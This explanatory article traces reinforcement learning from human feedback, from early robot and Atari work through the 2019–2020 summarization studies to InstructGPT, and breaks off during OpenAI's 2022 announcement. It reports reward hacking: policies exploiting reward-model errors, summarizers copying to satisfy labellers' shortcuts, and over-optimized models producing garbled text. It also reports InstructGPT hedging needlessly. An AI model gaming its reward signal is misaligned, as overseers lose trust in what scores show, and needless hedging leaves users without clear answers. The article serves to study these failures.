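# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its history, its use in industry, and how lab practice differs from published research

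## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a machine-learning model on people's judgments of its outputs. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-reward actions more frequent. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces the reward, which might be the score in a video game. RLHF replaces that rule with a second model, which learns from human judgments which outputs people prefer.

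Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had used RLHF to train the model. Today it is one part of post-training. Post-training covers everything a developer does to a model after building the base model, which can only predict text.

### Why text prediction does not give an assistant

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. To build a base model, a developer takes trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Formally, training minimizes the sum of −log π(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection, where π is the model's probability. This sum does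 not measure whether a text is helpful to a user.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2026) compares how two models complete the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms in two sentences, then stopped. Both models gave the right name, but the base model kept going because on the web a sentence like this one sits in the middle of a longer page, so more of the page is a good prediction. For the same reason, a base model may follow "What is the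 capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany.

Developers train a language model to capture the statistics of language but deploy it to serve a person's goals. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the same problem and adds that a bigger model is not automatically better at following a user's intent. Careful prompting only partly closes the gap.

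In most cases, a model can't be trained directly on the user's goal because nobody can write that goal down. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a funny reply, for which there is no formula. People can still tell which of two replies is funnier, and RLHF depends on that ability.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The classic recipe has three steps, and others copied the version by Ouyang and colleagues. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers, whom the developer pays to write or judge responses, write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) is still −log of the probability of the next token, but the text now consists of prompts and responses, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The loss normally counts only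 the tokens of the response, so the model practises answering questions rather than writing them.

Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Lambert says a good modern dataset has around a million, with much of the text written by other models.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model to respond to prompts. It treats one example response as the right one, token by token, and gives the model no information about which other responses would have been nearly as good, better, or terrible. It also needs people who can write the ideal response, and judging is often easier than writing. Lambert notes in *Lecture 1*, a slide deck that accompanies his book, that most people can say which of two poems is better but few can write a masterpiece.

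### The reward model

In the second step, the developer uses the SFT model to generate two or more responses to the same prompt, and a labeller records which is better. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 preference comparisons.

These comparisons train the reward model. It is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer, the one that produces token probabilities, has given way to a layer that outputs a single number. Given a prompt x and a response y, it returns a score r(x, y). The labellers never supplied any scores, only choices, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests that also underlies chess ratings. It gives each contestant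 a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r and simplifying gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

averaged over all the comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives the response that the labeller chose a score of 1.2 and the other a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. Had the labeller chosen the other response, the same scores would have implied a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. Each training step pushes the two scores apart with a force of one minus the predicted probability of the actual choice, here 0.27 in the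 first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently barely move it.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. Before the next step, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

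In Ouyang and colleagues' data, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose comparisons they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would, but it still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong.

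The formula assumes that a single score can represent the preferences of labellers who disagree. If 60 labellers out of 100 prefer A, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 0.41, whether all hundred were nearly indifferent or two camps firmly disagreed. Later training favours the majority's choice in both cases. Chaudhari and colleagues list the underlying assumptions that a numerical score can express what the user wants and that a neural network can learn that score from the available data. Ouyang and colleagues described their result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

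### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The third step uses reinforcement learning to improve the model, which is now called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It generates responses to a new set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. Labellers aren't involved in this step. Each episode consists of one prompt and one response, so training mostly avoids the long sequences of moves that make reinforcement learning hard in games.

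Training a policy only to maximize the reward model's score causes two problems. First, the policy collapses onto a narrow set of top-scoring responses, because giving probability to any others lowers the average score (Korbak and Perez, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). Second, the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, and the score then rises while quality falls (reward over-optimization). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this risk as the reason for restraining the policy.

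The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses that the policy itself generates. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and lowering it lets the policy move further from the reference to gain reward. A typical implementation adds the reward model's score once, at the end of the response, and applies the penalty at each token.

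The KL penalty can define part of the task as well as prevent accidents. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, labellers judged the style of a text, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the model close to the reference model.

This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out as a known result:

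π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best policy takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by a factor that grows with reward, and divides by Z(x), the sum over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take a prompt with just two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. Let the rewards be 1 and 0 and let β be 0.5. The factors are e^2, about 7.39, and e^0, which is 1. The new probabilities are therefore 7.39/8.39 and 1/8.39, or about 0.88 and 0.12. Working out the objective for this policy and for two alternatives shows why it stops there:

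| Probabilities of the two responses | Expected reward | KL from reference | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 (no change) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 and 0.12 (the optimum) | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 and 0.00 (always the better one) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Always giving the better response earns more reward, but the penalty outweighs the gain. The optimal policy gives the better response with probability above 0.9999 when β is 0.1, but only 0.55 when β is 5.

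The starting probabilities matter just as much. If the reference model had given the better response a probability of 0.01, the optimum at β = 0.5 would raise it only to about 0.07, and a response that starts at zero stays at zero. So under this objective, RLHF reweights what the reference model can already produce. This fits a common view that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has. Lambert, who has argued for this view, now thinks it probably holds only for lighter training recipes. He also reports that many developers who train models to reason switch off the KL penalty, and the formula doesn't apply without it.

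Korbak and Perez read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. They conclude that reinforcement learning is not a good formal framework for fine-tuning language models, because choosing the target distribution and finding a way to reach it are separate problems. Their view has some support, since two other methods pursue a similar target without a reinforcement learning algorithm. In rejection sampling, the developer generates several responses and fine-tunes on the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Nobody can compute the optimum exactly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

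### How PPO updates the policy

The early RLHF papers on language models used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to approach the optimum. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the algorithm for simulated robots and games. In RLHF, the policy generates a batch of responses, and PPO estimates an advantage for every token, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected at that point. The expectation comes from another model, the value function, which learns to predict the eventual reward. PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO, a later variant of PPO, has no value function and instead compares responses to the same prompt.

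Generating text takes a lot of compute, so it is more efficient to take several training steps on each batch. But the batch was generated by the policy as it was before the first step, so it represents the current policy less accurately after each one. PPO limits this problem by clipping. It computes the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the batch was generated, and removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, PPO raises the probability, but that token provides no incentive to go past 0.12 in this batch. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.08. Clipping does not limit the correction when the probability has moved in the opposite direction from the one the advantage favors.

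Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, none involving language, with three runs of each. They scored the results on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39. The last average was negative because on one task a running robot did far worse than random, so it exaggerates how badly training with neither usually goes.

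Clipping and the KL penalty in the RLHF objective are easy to confuse because both restrain the policy. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy from its state just before that batch. Many small, clipped steps can still take the policy very far from the SFT model, so the KL penalty discourages this by lowering the objective as the policy diverges from the reference model.

### Other sources of reward and data

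Much of this training now involves no human judgment of individual responses. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, for example 1 if the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. It needs no reward model, but it works only where such a check exists. With AI feedback, a model makes the judgments that a human labeller would otherwise make, often using written criteria. Lambert observes that RLHF took its name from human comparisons and that much of the feedback now comes from AI.

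On-policy data are responses generated by the model being trained, or by a closely related model. PPO generates new ones throughout training. A fixed dataset of comparisons between other models' responses is off-policy, and may contain little information about the mistakes this particular model makes.

When a company writes that it used reinforcement learning, the training signal could have come from human comparisons, AI feedback, automatic checks or any mixture of them.

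### Evidence about what companies do

According to Lambert, the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Outsiders' knowledge of it comes from documents that vary widely in reliability.

A paper with data and ablations is the best evidence. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a method and measure the difference, as Schulman and colleagues did with clipping. Ouyang and colleagues reported their dataset sizes, their loss functions, how often labellers agreed and how variants of the method compared. Other researchers can try to repeat such work, though Lambert warns that RLHF results are often noisy and hard to reproduce in a new setting.

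Technical reports come next. In these, a company describes how it built a particular model, but it usually includes fewer experiments and chooses to leave some details out. For instance, Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash describes training several specialist models and merging their skills into one model, but Lambert notes that Xiaomi did not report how many specialists it trained.

A sentence in a system card, the public document on a model's training, tests and safeguards, is weaker evidence still. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the things it improved for alignment. This is good evidence that OpenAI used reinforcement learning and changed the grading, but it doesn't show whether the grader was a person, a reward model, a model with written criteria or an automatic check. Accounts of training in these cards can also be very short,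 so a lab may use a method that its card doesn't mention. In the contents list of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the headings for training data and process, crowd workers and usage policy are all on page 10.

Lab staff who give talks and interviews or write posts know what their labs do, but they choose what to disclose and seldom include measurements. For example, Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, writes that updates from reinforcement learning "generally help the model a lot", but adds that this is hard to quantify. Inference by outsiders is the weakest kind of evidence. Lambert also writes that by 2026 models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training. He is well placed to guess, but he is an outsider on this point because his own models came from Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI.

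Even the best paper is direct evidence only about the model it describes, and the developer's product can differ from that model. The company may have trained the product later, on other data, or with steps that the paper leaves out. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with "slight differences in the data collection setup". Ouyang and colleagues report using 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts for the three steps of training InstructGPT. These figures are strong evidence about InstructGPT but only a rough guide to ChatGPT.

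## From robots and games to text summaries, 2008 to 2020

Researchers developed RLHF to train machines for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. An engineer would have to define the reward in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough version will often earn the reward without doing what anyone wanted. A person also can't easily demonstrate the movements if the robot has many joints and an inhuman shape, but can still judge how the robot moves. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, linked the difficulty of defining rewards to a wider worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that don't match human values.

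### TAMER and preference-based reinforcement learning

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) proposed a way for a person to train a program by scoring its actions. The trainer watches the program act and gives positive or negative scores. People take time to react, so the algorithm spreads each score over the program's recent actions. It then fits a model that predicts the score the trainer would give any action in any situation, and the program picks the action with the highest predicted score.

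Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that an action will lead to later, but a TAMER program counts only the immediate predicted score. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) quotes Knox and Stone's reason, which is that a trainer's feedback can already be a complete judgment of the long-term value of recent behaviour. For example, a trainer who sees a bad move in Tetris disapproves at once, before the stack reaches the top.

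In Tetris, Knox and Stone's programs cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) then reported that lay users could train programs in two domains without anyone defining a reward. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used deep neural networks to apply the idea to the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each trained a program for 15 minutes, and every program matched or beat its trainer's own average score. These tasks were quick to learn, but many others take a program hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for anyone to score in full.

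Preference-based reinforcement learning replaced scores with relative judgments, such as which of two behaviours is better. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups introduced it independently in 2011, and modern RLHF descends from it. Early methods mostly used comparisons to adjust the policy directly. Learning a reward from comparisons became common later. The name "RLHF" dates from 2021 and 2022.

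Kaufmann and colleagues now treat RLHF as the broader category and list seven types of feedback that can each train a reward model:

| Type of feedback | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Critique | Judges one piece of behaviour, often just as good or bad |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, or ranks several |
| Inter-temporal feedback | Marks where, within one recording, the program makes or loses progress |
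| Proxy reward | Offers or selects a rough reward function, which later feedback refines |
| Social behaviour | Reacts with facial expressions or gestures, without meaning to teach |
| Improvement | Takes over from the program or corrects what it did |
| Natural language | Describes in words what was wrong or what should change |

Other signals, such as pressing an emergency stop, carry too little information to train a reward model alone but can supplement these.

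Comparisons became the standard choice for language models. They are generally easier to give than ratings, and less prone to bias and inconsistency, because people judge each item against a visible alternative rather than a personal scale. But each comparison carries little information, so a reward model trained on them can learn to reward the wrong feature of the behaviour people preferred.

### Comparing clips of robots and Atari games

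Earlier preference-based methods worked on small problems, often with features that researchers had coded by hand, and some required people to compare entire runs. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train deep neural networks on harder tasks, so they made each judgment as quick as possible. A contractor watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called a tie or clicked "can't tell". Each judgment took three to five seconds on average. While contractors compared new clips of the policy's latest behaviour, the policy kept training and a reward predictor kept learning from the accumulated choices.

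The predictor gives a reward to each moment, and a clip's score R is the sum over its moments. The Bradley-Terry rule would set the chance that a person prefers clip 1 at σ(R₁ − R₂). Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because they make slips even when one clip is clearly better. This gives

P(clip 1 preferred) = 0.9 × σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05.

The predicted probability always stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so one mistaken click adds at most −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss, however far apart the two scores are.

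The system averaged the outputs of three predictors, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. To choose the next pairs of clips, it drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most. This was meant to focus people's time where predictions were least certain, but on some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

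People made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks, and the resulting policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. They made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the predictor could not use it. The policies improved substantially on most games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Qbert, the policy trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game rewards only overtaking. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because each curve for human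 feedback comes from a single training run.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to do repeated backflips and land upright. Nobody had written a reward function for a backflip, so the robot's performance could not be scored against one, and the evidence is a video. The result shows that the method could teach such a goal, but the researchers gave the feedback themselves, so it does not show that untrained contractors could have done the same.

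Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using automatic comparisons based on the true score, and the resulting policies performed poorly. A predictor trained on early behaviour learns only part of the true reward, and as the policy improves, the policy reaches situations the predictor has never seen. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

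They estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already so close, they saw limited value in further reducing the number of comparisons.

### Summarizers that learned to copy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied the method to text in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Labellers from the company Scale AI read a passage and picked the best of four outputs. One task was to continue a story in a cheerful style, and another was to continue it in a vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred text from models trained with 5,000 labels to the original model's text 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. They also preferred the cheerful model 77% of the time to one trained on the scores of an automatic sentiment classifier. This supports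 the premise of RLHF, since human judgments gave a better result than a ready-made measure of the same quality.

The other two tasks, summarizing news articles and Reddit posts, used 60,000 labels each. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. The model had mostly learned to copy, so these figures don't show that it summarized better than people. It took 71% of its sentences straight from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. It had some skill in choosing what to copy, such as skipping greetings at the start of a post, but labellers slightly preferred a summary made of just the source's first three sentences.

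The researchers offered two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, against 8 from a model trained only to imitate human summaries. But this doesn't explain why labellers strongly preferred the copying model's summaries to human ones. The second explanation is that labellers could work faster by checking whether each sentence appeared in the source, and the model learned to produce summaries that passed this check. Labellers and researchers chose the same output out of four only about 40% of the time, while two researchers agreed about 60% of the time and chance would give 25%.

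The team missed the problem partly because labelling and training ran at the same time. This seemed worthwhile for summaries, where labellers preferred the resulting model to one trained on labels of the original model's outputs about two-thirds of the time. But it left little time for quality control. By the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels had already gone into the reward model. A bug in any one part also stopped the whole system.

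A different bug reversed the system's goal without stopping it from running. While reorganizing the code, someone accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. This would have reversed the whole objective, reward − β × KL, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two errors cancelled for that term, so the model maximized −reward − β × KL and learned to write text that read naturally but would be rated as badly as possible. Without the second flip, the model would have been rewarded for moving away from normal language and would have produced gibberish. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a run, as workers on Toyota's production lines can.

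### Larger batches and closer contact with labellers

A year later, several of the same researchers returned to Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They made two changes to how they collected labels. First, they sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model between batches on everything collected so far, which kept the data reasonably fresh and left time to check it. Second, they worked directly with the labellers and paid them by the hour. New labellers went through paid training and saw, for some comparisons, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers dealt with hard cases through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls, and they dismissed the weakest performers.

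Labellers also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another (77% and 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error).

The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only imitated the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. After a statistical correction for length, people still preferred summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model to the human ones about 65% of the time.

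This is much stronger evidence than the 2019 result, because Stiennon and colleagues had checked that labellers were judging what the researchers cared about. But it does not show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than written examples. A fair test would have required paying labellers to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, which the researchers said they could not afford.

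They also reported that the work was less orderly than their diagram, which shows a loop of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training a policy. They changed the procedure as they went and had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to compare. They thought a simpler approach would probably give the same results.

### When more optimization makes summaries worse

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimize a policy against one reward model. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model's scores kept rising, but labellers liked the summaries less and less. This effect is called reward over-optimization, and later researchers fitted scaling laws to it.

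The most extreme policy produced garbled text. For a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of unrelated posts repeated the same odd phrases and often ended with "pls halp". This policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies behind the main results. A policy can therefore move some way from its starting point and improve, but the reward model's score won't show when it has gone too far, and detecting that here took new human judgments.

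Tests on the final reward models found specific errors that a policy could exploit. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the better version only about 65% of the time, while people did so about 76% of the time. The smaller model usually scored a summary higher when someone added "What should I do?" to the end, even for posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice. About two-thirds of the training posts were about relationships, and many of those asked for advice, which probably explains the error and may also explain the pleas for help in the garbled summaries.

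Selecting summaries by ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, also led to over-optimization. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with a reward model.

### Practical lessons in print by 2020

Before OpenAI began to sell models trained with human feedback, its researchers had described most of the method's main difficulties in published work. They had reported that a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes, that a policy learns labellers' shortcuts along with their preferences, and that the quality of the output can fall while the reward rises.

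Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one label per comparison so that they could have more comparisons. Removing labels that seemed unreliable generally made the reward model less accurate. Doubling the amount of data raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 graphics processors for a day.

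For summaries, the researchers treated their own opinion as the standard and trained labellers to match it. They warned that this would probably be inappropriate for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and recommended that members of the affected groups help define good behaviour and work as labellers. Of the labellers who answered their optional survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

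## InstructGPT and the OpenAI models mistaken for it

The summarization work of 2020 trained models for one task, and Ouyang and colleagues applied the same three steps to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Those customers used GPT-3, OpenAI's main base model at the time, through an API, which lets outside software send prompts to a model. Labellers sorted a large sample of the prompts. About 46% asked for new text such as stories or adverts, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas, and only 4% asked for summaries.

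OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for both the models in this paper and the models it sold, but trained the two differently. For most of 2022, many people who studied the commercial models did not know this.

### The labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text, rank model outputs, write responses to delicate prompts, and name the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and ranking tasks, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written responses. These were soft limits, and the final choice was subjective.

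A second group of contractors, who came from the same suppliers but took no screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The test therefore probably didn't create agreement by selecting people who think like the researchers. The second group produced no training data, and it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on the screening, but weaker evidence about the wider public, since both groups came from the same pool. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

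The instructions for InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. The researchers said the evaluation order reflected what they really cared about, but training for it meant deciding when a model should refuse, which they left to later work. The largest InstructGPT model responded to a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught with suggestions to switch bar codes and bribe an employee.

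### The datasets and the reward model

People seldom wrote instructions to GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first prompts. OpenAI used these to train an early InstructGPT by supervised fine-tuning alone, and released it as a beta in early 2021. It then collected prompts from people who tried the beta in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. The page displayed a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The team took no prompts from customers' live products and kept at most about 200 from each organization.

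| Training step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 |

Customers therefore had little influence on the examples the model imitated, but they supplied 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for PPO. The first row also overstates how varied the labellers' prompts were, because the team turned some of the labellers' instructions into several training examples each.

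One reward model with 6 billion parameters scored policies of all three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters). Training a reward model with 175 billion parameters was sometimes unstable, and using one would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed.

The rankings also led the reward model to overfit, meaning that it learned the particular examples instead of a general rule. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on the same response up to eight times in a single pass through the data. The researchers solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as one training example. This also saved computation, because the model had to score each response only once.

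A developer can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons of each improved policy's outputs. For InstructGPT, however, most comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, and only some involved PPO models.

### Mixing pre-training text into PPO

PPO ran for 256,000 episodes, so the policy saw each prompt about eight times. The resulting policies did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. The paper calls this loss an alignment tax and warns that developers may not adopt a method that makes models less capable.

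To reduce the loss, the researchers continued to train the policy on GPT-3's original training text during PPO. The objective became

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ × average log π(pre-training text),

with β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. The last term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text. At each update, the system works out one adjustment from the reward and another from the pre-training text, multiplies the second by γ, and adds the two. It used eight pre-training examples for every episode, which doubled the training time. The researchers named this variant PPO-ptx, and it is what "InstructGPT" normally means in their paper.

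These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning with facts in a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, picking the likeliest continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

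F1 and BLEU measure overlap with reference answers, and higher is better. Mixing in pre-training text recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and raised the model's HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but it barely helped on DROP. Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the DROP score almost as much, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause. When the prompt included worked examples, PPO-ptx scored 33.3 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3, which suggests that PPO-ptx had kept much of the ability but used it less readily without examples.

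The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to keep the policy closer to GPT-3, the reference model. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the penalty did not fully restore the lost performance, and the reward fell sharply.

### How InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had not used in training. Those customers had written the prompts for InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

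The small model beat the large GPT-3 at doing what customers asked, but this does not mean it was more capable in general. On HellaSwag, it got 55% right, compared with 78% for the large GPT-3.

The paper also separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitation by comparing the largest InstructGPT model with a supervised model of the same size. Labellers preferred the InstructGPT model about 73% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

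InstructGPT also hedged too much. It sometimes replied that a question had no single answer when one answer was fairly clear. The researchers suspected this was because they had instructed labellers to reward epistemic humility, which the reward model then learned to score highly.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to "a set of labelers' preferences", and that the instructions, the people giving them, and the fact that labeling was a paid job had all influenced those preferences. They named themselves as a second source of preferences, since they wrote the guidelines and settled difficult cases in a chat room, and customers as a third, because customers chose the prompts. A customer's interests can also differ from those of its own users, for example if it wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform.

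The researchers added that these customers did not represent everyone who uses language models. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They thought it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once, and suggested training models that different groups could adapt.

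### The commercial models and the essay that blamed RLHF

OpenAI announced its instruction-following models on 27 January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. In the main text, OpenAI named RLHF as the core technique, described its three steps, reported the preference results, and said that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on its API. In a footnote to that last statement, it said the API models were updated versions trained on the same human feedback data, using a "similar but slightly different training method" that it promised to describe in a forthcoming publication.

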